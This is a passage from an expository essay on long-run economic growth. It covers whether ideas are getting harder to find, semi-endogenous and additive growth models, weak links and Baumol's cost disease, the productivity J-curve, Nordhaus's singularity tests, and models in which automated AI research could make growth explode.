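Errors in price indexes would not have to be very large to explain much of the measured slowdown. If they lowered measured growth by 0.4 percentage points a year more after 1972 than before, correcting them would eliminate about half of the 0.79-point fall in Gordon's adjusted TFP growth. Errors in machinery prices matter less because they affect inputs as well as output. Gordon's corrections to equipment prices changed TFP growth by only 0.17 points a year between 1947 and 1983.

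Other evidence suggests that the statistics missed earlier progress too. Researchers found that the quality-adjusted price of cars fell steeply between 1906 and 1941, and that tractor prices fell similarly. Gordon has also stressed that GDP did not include the benefits of replacing outhouses with sewers or clearing horse manure from the streets. Counting such gains would make the special century look even more exceptional. The net effect of these errors on Gordon's wave is unknown, so the size of the 1970s slowdown is much less certain than that of the one after 2004.

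## Whether harder research means slower growth

Growth does not have to slow when research gets harder. If each new idea takes twice as much research as before, a country can keep growing at the same rate by doing twice as much. How long it can keep this up depends mainly on where the extra researchers come from.

### Steady growth from rising effort

In 1990, Romer published an influential model in which a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Charles Jones, who later worked with Bloom, pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. On Romer's model, the growth rate should have risen about fivefold, but it had not risen by anything close to that.

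Jones proposed what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas drive growth but get harder to find. Its main equation is

Ȧ/A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP, and Ȧ/A is its percentage growth rate. S is research effort and k is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling effort doubles growth, and less than 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of TFP makes a further 1% gain eight times as hard. In Romer's model, β is 0.

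Growth is steady when extra effort exactly offsets extra difficulty. S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β rises at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

steady growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, which is close to what Bloom's team found for the American economy, research effort growing by 4% a year supports TFP growth of about 1.3%. Effort growing by 1% supports only about 0.3%. In the first case, research productivity halves every 18 years, yet the economy keeps growing exponentially.

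The writer Jason Crawford stresses this point in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, adding that if rising difficulty were the only force, growth would have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy ideas were available. An explanation of the recent slowdown should therefore identify something that changed in the mid-twentieth century.

One possible cause is slower growth in research effort. Crawford doubts that slower population growth has caused the slowdown so far, because the number of researchers has kept rising. But in this model, TFP growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising by the same percentage each year. The table starts with TFP growing steadily at 1.33% a year, again with λ = 1 and β = 3, and shows what happens if the growth rate of research effort changes from 4% a year to another rate.

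| Change in effort (% a year) | TFP growth after 20 years (%) | After 50 years (%) | After 100 years (%) | Eventually (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| +1 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0 |

The decline is gradual. With a constant number of researchers, growth takes 25 years to halve, and TFP never stops rising altogether.

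Crawford also argues that better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes, help researchers find ideas. They do, but the estimate of β already includes their effect. Tools improved in each decade that Bloom's team studied, yet each percentage point of growth still took far more research effort. To keep growth steady with smaller increases in effort, tools would have to improve research more than they have in the past.

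### Why population matters

Research effort can grow because the population grows or because a larger share of people and income goes into research. The share cannot rise forever. If effort grows by 4% a year and population by 1%, research's share of the economy doubles every 24 years. Starting from a hypothetical 3%, it would reach 100% in about 120 years. So in the very long run, research effort can grow no faster than the population, and TFP growth depends on population growth.

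This makes the steadiness of past growth a little surprising. American GDP per person has grown by about 1.5% a year for 200 years, according to Boppart and Klenow's lecture slides on growth, *Chapter 13* (2026). Over the same period, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The semi-endogenous model can explain steady growth despite this fall if a growing share of the workforce went into research and Americans made more use of foreign ideas. But the model doesn't explain why these changes offset slower population growth so neatly, and they cannot continue indefinitely.

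Charles Jones has also worked out that growth ends if the population shrinks. If research effort falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 times this year's amount. In the equation, with λ = 1, β = 3 and TFP growth starting at 1.33%, that is enough to raise TFP by a total of 71%. Living standards would then level off while the population kept falling.

This is a much gloomier prospect than slow, steady growth, and it does not require people to run out of ideas. It assumes that only people do research and that birth rates stay too low to maintain the population.

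### Acceleration before birth rates fell

The same link between people and ideas can also make growth explosive. Before the industrial era, better technology mostly raised the population rather than income per person. The larger population then produced more ideas, which allowed it to grow further.

Suppose that food production depends on technology, labor and a fixed amount of land, and that land has a weight of one quarter. If income per person stays at subsistence level, doubling technology supports 16 times as many people. With β = 3, it also makes research eight times as hard, but there are 16 times as many potential researchers, so the growth rate of technology doubles.

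The economist Michael Kremer tested a model of this kind in 1993, using estimates of world population over the last million years. For the period up to 1960, he found that each doubling of the population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3. This corresponds to an r of about 2.2 in Ord's equation.

Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied a related model to total world output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks such as epidemics, so the model allowed for many possible histories. Each doubling of world output raised its growth rate by about 46%, which corresponds to an r of 1.55. When he projected the model forward from 2019, the median simulated path reached infinite output in 2047.

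Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and could either accelerate greatly or collapse. In one version of his model, economic activity uses up natural resources, and accelerating growth turns into a crash.

The data are weakest for the distant past, where Roodman had to assume that people lived on about $400 a year. But when he raised or lowered these early figures, the forecast date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

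A more serious problem is that since 1960, world output has grown more slowly than the model predicts, and the shortfall has widened. By a rough calculation that ignores random shocks, output would have needed to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to explode in 2047. It grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

The fall in birth rates explains much of this. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. As people became richer, they had smaller families, so extra output no longer produced many extra researchers. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues also missed this change in 1960, when they extrapolated from past growth and projected that the population would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026.

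Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, concludes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that one theory can explain both periods: growth can be explosive when more output leads to more people, but is only exponential when population grows exponentially. If so, past acceleration is good evidence about what happens when the supply of researchers responds to output, but poor evidence that growth will accelerate while that supply does not respond.

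Even if research gets harder as much as Bloom's team estimates, that would not prevent an explosion if that response returned. In Roodman's illustrative model, people, skills and capital all increase with output. He calculates that β would have to reach 10 before the economy could settle at a constant level of output instead of tending to explode or collapse. He gets a β of about 4 when he adjusts Bloom's data to fit his model.

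### Growth with a constant number of researchers

In another family of models, growth does not depend on a rising number of researchers. A larger population develops more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same. For example, 100 researchers might improve each of 10 products by 1.5% a year. If the population doubles, 200 researchers improve 20 products at the same rate. If the population stops growing, that rate continues.

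Bloom's team offered its studies of individual products as evidence against such models. But Philippe Aghion and his coauthors replied in 2025 that firms may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with a new one. The economy as a whole could then keep growing with constant research effort, even as research on each old product got harder.

The economist Philip Trammell describes this debate in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* and raises a different objection. If progress is proportional to effort and ten researchers can improve a product by 1.5% a year, 100 researchers could improve it by 15%. Almost all of these models imply that a country could grow enormously faster by concentrating its research on very few products, because people would soon have so much of each that they wouldn't miss the others. Any government could have tried this,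 so such a large opportunity seems unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

Trammell found one model that avoids the problem, published by Alwyn Young in 1998. Young assumes that adding researchers to a single product quickly stops helping. This is plausible, since even a huge team could not double a factory's efficiency in five minutes. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity.

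In the semi-endogenous model, growth fades if the population stops growing, whereas in the models with expanding variety it can continue. Past data distinguish the models poorly because population and research effort were both rising.

### Philippon's finding that TFP grows by constant amounts

Philippon doubts that TFP ever grew at a steady exponential rate. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that it rises by a constant amount each year. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was growth of 2.45% at the start, but only about 0.9% by 2019. On this view, most of the postwar slowdown in American TFP growth comes from expressing constant yearly gains as percentages of a rising level.

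Incomes would still rise by larger and larger amounts, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. If capital's share of income is 30%, a doubling of TFP eventually raises output per hour by a factor of 2.7. But percentage growth in incomes would approach zero.

Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. TFP stayed close to the line and fell far below the curve. He also made forecasts for each year since the start of the twentieth century, using only earlier data. The exponential model's errors were about 24% larger than the additive model's over ten years and 44% larger over twenty. The additive model also did better in each of the 23 countries he studied, and it fits the rapid growth of Taiwan and South Korea well.

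However, the linear trend has had breaks. American TFP began to rise by larger amounts around 1930, which Philippon links to the spread of electricity. In Britain, he finds earlier breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. He thinks general-purpose technologies caused most such breaks.

The additive model does not explain every slowdown, either. The average yearly gain in TFP, as a percentage of the American level in 1947, fell from 3.7% before 1991 to 1.6% afterward in the euro area, and from 2.9% to 1.2% in Japan. The American gain rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.7%. Since all three had access to much the same technology, a worldwide shortage of ideas is a poor explanation for the difference.

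American TFP follows a straight line only if it includes the effect of better schooling. When Philippon removed that effect, the yearly gains seemed to shrink over time, although the trend was not statistically clear. Gordon argues that schooling can't improve as much again. If he is right, future gains may be smaller.

#### How strong the evidence is

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned the 2022 result by comparing how probable the data were under each model. American TFP data since 1954 were about 50 times more probable under the additive model, but most of that advantage came from growth becoming less volatile. In the additive model, a shock of a given size becomes a smaller percentage as TFP rises, so the model automatically allows for less volatile growth. Once both models allowed volatility to change, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would raise someone's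 confidence in the additive model from 50% to only 61%.

The post also compared the models on British data going back to the thirteenth century. When both models could change trend at the dates Philippon had chosen, the exponential model did far better. The author warned against taking the exact ratio seriously, and the British figures are rough estimates based on GDP per person.

Philippon returned to the question with Callum Jones and David López-Salido in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They started with 90% confidence in the exponential model and updated it according to how well each model had forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s. By 2022, their confidence in the additive model was close to 100%, even when they let volatility change three times in both models.

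The different results partly reflect different tests. The LessWrong post judged the models on changes from one year to the next, over which a straight line and a gentle curve are almost identical. The 2026 test is more informative because it used ten-year forecasts, and the two diverge over that period. But ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years share nine years of data, so they are far from independent. The researchers reduced the weight of the evidence by three-quarters, which helps, but near-certainty still seems too strong.

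The 2026 paper also found that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions had mostly followed the additive pattern. This supports the model as a practical guide, though forecasters may simply have lowered their expectations after years of disappointing growth. The team concedes that it can rule out only strongly curved growth, and that TFP might follow a gentler curve. A version from the National Bureau of Economic Research calls American TFP growth "conditionally additive", which allows the size of the yearly gains to change.

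The semi-endogenous equation allows TFP to rise by a constant amount each year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this happens when research effort grows twice as fast as TFP, and the yearly gains increase if effort grows faster than that. Philippon's finding therefore describes TFP's path but does not explain why research effort rose so much without producing larger gains.

### What conflicts with accelerating returns

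Kurzweil's basic model has a β of 0, and any higher value makes growth fade unless research effort keeps rising. In the semi-endogenous model, exponentially growing investment eventually produces steady growth, not the rising growth rate Kurzweil expected. If β is 3, investment growing by 9% a year eventually supports growth of only 3%.

However, the semi-endogenous model conflicts with lasting acceleration only while people do the research. Extra output no longer leads to enough extra people, but it could pay for more machines. If machines could replace human researchers, the old feedback might return. The models with expanding variety also predict steady growth with human researchers, and Trammell finds that full automation could make growth accelerate in them too.

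Philippon's finding conflicts more directly with accelerating returns across the economy, because it implies that TFP did not grow even exponentially for most of the postwar period. His explanation also challenges Kurzweil's feedback loop. Philippon points out that a microscope may help scientists discover new drugs, but growth becomes exponential only if those drugs help to build better microscopes. He accepts that computer chips come closer to this pattern than most products, but doubts that services could follow it without "a true AI revolution".

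*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's law as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last. Philippon similarly describes long-run growth as a series of straight lines that get steeper. But if paradigm shifts came twice as often every decade, as Kurzweil estimated, the breaks between Philippon's lines should be getting closer together. Philippon found about 150 years between the first two breaks and 100 between the second and third, and the American data show no clear upward break in the nine decades after that.

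## Exponential progress in computing alongside steady or slowing economic growth

The nine decades without a clear upward break in American TFP include the whole history of electronic computing. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This must be a continuously compounded rate, because a 53% drop every year would have cut the cost by a factor of about 10²⁴, more than his chart covers. The equivalent annual fall is about 41%, so a dollar bought about 70% more computing each year.

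In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones, a growth economist who worked with Bloom, contrasts progress in computing with growth in American living standards. He writes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026), while American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

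| | Growth per year | Increase over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, at Nordhaus's average rate | 70% | about 300 billion times |
| A desktop compared with the best computers of the early 1970s | 45% | about 100 million times |
| American income per person | 2% | 2.7 times |

The second row shows a smaller gain than the first because it isn't adjusted for price. The best computers of the early 1970s cost millions of dollars.

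The recent slowdown is also hard to see in the 2% average. By Vollrath's figures, GDP per person grew by only 1% a year from 2000 to 2016. Sixteen years at 1% instead of 2% leaves income about 15% below the trend. On Jones's chart, which runs from $4,000 to $64,000 on a ratio scale, that gap takes up only about 6% of the height, so growth can look steady over 150 years even if it has slowed a great deal in the last 20.

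### Weak links

Jones uses the idea of weak links to explain why exponential progress in computing has not sped up economic growth. Weak links are essential tasks that limit total output however well the other tasks are done. Kremer published a theory of this kind in 1993, inspired partly by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Jones gives the example from his own work that a computer can do a huge matrix calculation almost instantly, but a researcher still has to decide which calculation to do and what hypothesis to test.

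A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so let

Y = 1 / (0.02/Y₁ + 0.98/Y₂)

where Y is total output, Y₁ is the output of software and Y₂ is the output of everything else. All three are set to 1 today.

| Change | Effect on total output |
|---|---|
| Twice as much software | +1.0% |
| Ten times as much software | +1.8% |
| Unlimited software | +2.0% |
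| 10% more of everything else | +9.8% |

With unlimited software, 0.02/Y₁ falls to zero and Y rises to 1/0.98, or about 1.02, a result Jones also gives in his slides for a May 2026 talk. Improving everything else by 10% would raise Y by almost five times as much.

Delivery times work the same way. If a package spends 2 hours in a sorting center and 98 hours on trucks, instant sorting cuts the delivery time by only 2%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

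The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace an expensive input with a cheap one. If the relative price of an input falls by 1% and producers use 0.5% more of it relative to other inputs, the elasticity is 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a general version of the formula that allows other values. If the elasticity σ is below 1, making a share s of the economy unlimited multiplies output by (1 − s) to the power −σ/(1 − σ).

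| Elasticity | Gain from making 2% of the economy unlimited | Gain from making 50% unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1,500% |

The gain from better software alone is small whether the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 0.2 or 0.5, but the elasticity makes an enormous difference for a technology that affects half the economy. In an illustrative calculation in Jones's essay, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That result matches an elasticity of 0.2. His 2% gain for software matches 0.5, which would double GDP in the AI example. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output would have no limit. The argument therefore explains convincingly why better software alone has not transformed growth, but it is much less certain how far it would limit the gains from a technology that could do half of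 all work.

### Computing's share of the economy

As computing got cheaper, businesses would spend a growing share of their money on it if it were easy to substitute for other inputs, and a shrinking share if it were hard to substitute. According to survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), a write-up of one of Jones's talks, income from computers peaked at just under 4.5% of American GDP in 2000 and has since fallen to about 3%. Jones (2025) gave lower figures in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, where he said the share rose from 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s and then fell to 2%. In both accounts, the share has fallen by about a third from its peak.

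This supports the weak-links explanation, though not in its simplest form. In the worked formula, making software 1,000 times as abundant would cut its share of the economy from 2% to about 0.002%. Computing power per dollar has risen more than 1,000-fold since 2000, yet computing's share has fallen by only a third. That share also rose during the 1990s, when prices were falling quickly.

The likely reason is that businesses kept using computers for new tasks, even as cheaper computers reduced the spending on each task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their TFP growth from 1950 to 2023, even with the same improvement in machines. The exact number may be unreliable because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks had been automated. But it makes sense that faster machines add little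 to growth until firms use them for more tasks.

Jones's critics also make their strongest objection here. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects to the low elasticity and to a model with a fixed list of tasks, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for instance, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But people can also drop a task altogether, as e-mail ended the need to carry many letters, so a task that limits output today may stop limiting it even if no machine ever learns to do it.

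*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links, which economists think seriously constrain growth. The history of computing supports the economists as long as people still do many essential tasks, but it doesn't show how many such tasks will remain.

### Baumol's argument about services

Some industries, such as manufacturing, produce more per worker every year, while others, such as hairdressing and live music, hardly can. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol argued that the second kind would take a growing share of spending and drag down average growth, an effect economists call cost disease.

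Suppose people spend half their money on phones and half on haircuts, and always buy the same number of haircuts per phone. Phone makers become 5% more productive every year, and barbers never do. At first, average productivity grows by 2.5% a year. But barbers' wages have to keep up with those in phone factories, or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts get more expensive relative to phones. After 50 years, haircuts take 92% of spending and average productivity grows by only 0.4% a year, even though phone makers still become 5% more productive every year.

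Nordhaus tested this using 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. As Baumol predicted, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. But this lowered overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. That is comparable to the 0.2 points Vollrath attributes to the shift toward services, and it explains only a small part of the slowdown.

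Information technology was an exception to the general pattern. Prices of telecommunications, internet services and similar products fell while their share of consumer spending rose, so Baumol's effect has not stopped people from spending more on digital products. But even if people eventually spent almost everything on these products, consumption would grow only about as fast as productivity in those industries. Nordhaus points out that growth without limit would require computers to replace other inputs in production.

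### Solow's remark and the electric factory

Another explanation is that computers raise growth only after a long delay. In 1987 Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Bove 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*). Businesses had been buying computers for decades by then, yet productivity growth had been weak since the early 1970s.

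Paul David replied in 1990 by comparing computers to electricity. In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An observer that year could easily have concluded electricity was a disappointment.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had been built for steam. One large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. According to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, this produced almost no measurable gain in productivity. The large gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy shafts,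 so they could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links this new kind of factory to a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. The new factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labor, so total factor productivity rose too. Even then the change took a long time, and Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, dated its completion to the 1940s.

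### The revival of 1996–2004

David's argument looked prescient when American productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s. Output per hour grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster from 1995 to 2004 than over the next decade. Nine years of that extra growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. This was a valuable gain, but far from the permanent acceleration Kurzweil expected.

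Part of the revival came from making computers rather than using them. In the late 1990s, computer and communications equipment manufacturing was a large enough share of business output that productivity growth of 20% a year in the industry would have added almost 0.6 percentage points to overall productivity growth. By 2014 that share had shrunk so much that the same growth would have added only 0.1 points. Computers could keep improving at the same pace but contribute less to American productivity growth, because other countries made more of them.

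Retailers and wholesalers also gained by using computers to manage stock and deliveries. A shop gains a lot when it first replaces paper records with a good inventory system, but less when it upgrades to a somewhat better one ten years later. That may be why growth in these industries slowed after 2004, although the slowdown could also be a pause before the next reorganization.

The slowdown had lasted more than 15 years when Syverson (2022), in a talk titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reported that growth in Australian output per hour had fallen from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–21. Delay explains the situation in 1987 very well, because faster growth followed within a decade. It explains the slowdown after 2004 less well, because most businesses had by then been using computers for many years. The explanation is also difficult to refute unless its supporters specify how long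 the delay can last.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe how a delay of this kind distorts the statistics. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, are used across most of the economy. To benefit from one, firms have to train workers and redesign how they operate. These changes are an investment, but statisticians miss much of it because nobody buys or sells a firm's redesigned operations.

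Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its operations around new software. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the 10 workers are building something valuable. When they return to production, the better-organized firm makes 115 units, and measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. Statisticians credit the full gain over the original 100 units to TFP because they never counted the redesign as capital. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

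Counting the investments that accompany computer hardware and software raises American total factor productivity to 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004.

These two numbers limit how much of the slowdown the J-curve can explain. The gap widened by about 4% over 13 years, so official TFP growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year after 2004. That is less than a quarter of the 1.33-point TFP slowdown that Byrne and colleagues measured. The share explained is smaller still because official figures also understated growth before 2004, when an 11.3% gap had already built up. The J-curve is good evidence that computers contributed more than the statistics recorded, but much weaker evidence that the slowdown after 2004 was not real.

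It makes the testable prediction that measured growth should be unusually fast for some years once firms spend less on reorganizing and start to benefit from what they have built. San Francisco Fed researchers suggested in May 2026 that AI might have put the economy in a position like that of the mid-1990s, but warned that such a boom is hard to recognize as it begins.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

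To look for earlier warning signs, Nordhaus modeled an economy with two inputs, labor and "information capital" (computers, software and similar assets). If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, labor limits growth, and growth in output per person eventually falls to zero unless something besides information capital improves. If it is above 1, information capital gradually replaces labor as the main input, and growth becomes self-reinforcing because the economy can produce more information capital.

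In one simulation, the elasticity was 1.25 and information capital improved by 10% a year. Growth was unremarkable for decades, then exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happened even though the rate of innovation never changed. Wages also soared, because labor's share of income shrank more slowly than total income grew.

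Nordhaus applied the six tests implied by the model to American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

| What an approaching singularity should produce | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s and slow growth since 1970, with TFP up 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
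| A rising share of income going to capital | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the overall ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital taking a rising share of all capital | A rise, especially in intellectual property such as software, but a recent fall for computers | Positive |
| Fast TFP growth in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

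The last test is for mismeasurement. If computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that buy them would seem to get more output from the same inputs, and their TFP would rise quickly.

Even the two positive results suggest a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. At the rate of increase since 2000, capital would not reach that share until 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to rise far enough. Nordhaus published the final version of the study in 2021.

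Newer evidence mostly makes the result less favorable to a singularity. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.5, below 1. Official TFP growth in 2025 was 0.8%, below the 1.0% Nordhaus found. Capital's share of income has continued to rise slightly, according to Jones's 2025 talk, but computing's share has fallen. Nordhaus's model would require the extra income to go to computers, and that does not seem to be happening.

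These tests are better at ruling out an acceleration already under way than at forecasting a new one. They assume that capital replaces labor gradually and that the elasticity stays constant. Jones and Tonetti note that the economy's overall elasticity can change when firms decide which tasks to automate. If AI became able to do many tasks that earlier computers could not, the elasticity might rise quickly, and a trend fitted to pre-2015 data would not predict the rise.

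### How great inventions may have kept growth at 2%

Jones suggests that electricity, antibiotics and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, which would explain why the growth rate stayed steady despite these inventions. Improvements to any one technology eventually become harder to find, so an economy with only steam engines would have run into diminishing returns. Electricity provided a new set of improvements, and later technologies did the same. If growth would otherwise have dropped to 1%, an invention that adds a full percentage point keeps it at 2%.

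This interpretation weakens Kurzweil's economic forecast but is consistent with his evidence about computers. A technology can improve exponentially and change how everyone lives without changing the rate of economic growth. AI could be the next such technology, and in Jones's pessimistic scenario, growth continues at 2% for another 50 years.

Gordon and Cowen face a different problem. They can accept that growth needs a succession of great inventions, but weak growth since 2004 cannot show that computers were a minor invention, because growth might have been even weaker without them.

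Jones's interpretation is hard to test because nobody can observe the United States without electricity or computers, so economists could credit almost any invention with preventing a slowdown of any size. The interpretation also does not explain why new technologies arrived at the right time, and had about the right effect, to keep growth near 2% for so long. It is a plausible account of past growth, but it gives only a weak reason to expect exactly 2% in the future.

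Jones thinks AI might break the pattern. Earlier machines always left people with essential tasks, whereas AI and robots might eventually do all of them. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person could, but expected productivity growth to be "not greatly accelerated". Nordhaus thinks that if the first prediction came true, the second would probably be wrong. Jones agrees that growth could then accelerate sharply, but expects the last weak links to delay it. In his main simulation with Tonetti, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075.

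## Growth models in which AI does the research

Jones and Tonetti forecast a slow acceleration, but other economists have built models in which AI makes growth explode within a few years. Both groups start from the argument that machines could restore the old feedback between output and research, because extra output can buy more machine researchers even when it no longer leads to more people.

Automating research might be enough to outpace diminishing returns. Suppose machines did all research, and ideas got harder to find as quickly as Bloom's team estimates for the American economy. Each doubling of TFP would make further progress about eight times as hard, but it would also raise output by a factor of about 2.7 once firms had invested in extra capital. An economy that spent a fixed share of its income on machine researchers could then afford 2.7 times as many. To keep TFP growing at the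 same rate, each dollar would also have to buy about three times as much research as before.

Computing power per dollar has tripled every two or three years for decades, whereas TFP growing at 1% a year takes 70 years to double. Research needs more than computing, but growth would probably accelerate a great deal if machines could do all of the research. Most of the disagreement is about how soon they could, and how fast the economy can grow while people still do part of the work.

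### Feedback between fields of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can help design chips, and better chips can run more copies of the software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Both loops existed before AI but were weaker, because better chips did not increase the number of chip designers.

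Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A simplified version has two sectors, software and hardware, and a fixed number of people. Suppose software improves until further software research is 1% harder. The better software also does more research, which raises total research by a% in software and c% in hardware. Likewise, hardware progress that makes hardware research 1% harder raises total research by b% in hardware and d% in software.

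If a or b is above 1, that sector can keep accelerating by itself. If both are below 1, growth is explosive when

c × d > (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The left side measures how much the sectors help each other, and the right side measures how far each falls short of explosive growth alone. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5, so the right side is 0.1. If c is 0.4 and d is 0.3, the left side is 0.12 and growth explodes, though it wouldn't in either sector alone. If c is only 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and growth eventually slows. The economic loop raises all four numbers, because extra income buys more machines and laboratories for both sectors.

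Davidson and his coauthors also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. This singularity is mathematical, and physical limits would stop a real economy before it got there. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research and does not predict when it will happen.

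The 5% figure depends on how easily research tasks can replace one another. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited machine work on 5% of a sector's research would raise its total research by only about 2%, so automating a fixed 5% could not keep that sector accelerating. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

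### Whether AI software can keep improving itself

The six-year simulation fully automates only the software sector. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli (2026) of the research organization GovAI, examines whether software progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stayed fixed. The paper estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks instead of assuming full automation.

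In this model, AI has to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a given computer does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks, which adds no machine researchers.

Each has a rate of return, and both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating:

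efficiency return = λ × η ÷ β

capability return = λ × μ ÷ [(1 − σ) × β]

As in the semi-endogenous model, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ accounts for duplicated work, but here both describe AI research only. For each 1% improvement in AI technology, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and the closer it is to 1, the less the remaining human tasks limit research.

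Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by comparing efficiency growth with the growth of research staff. The computing needed for a given task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The capability estimate uses data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, and the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% chance of success has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli converts this into a share of research work and gets a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

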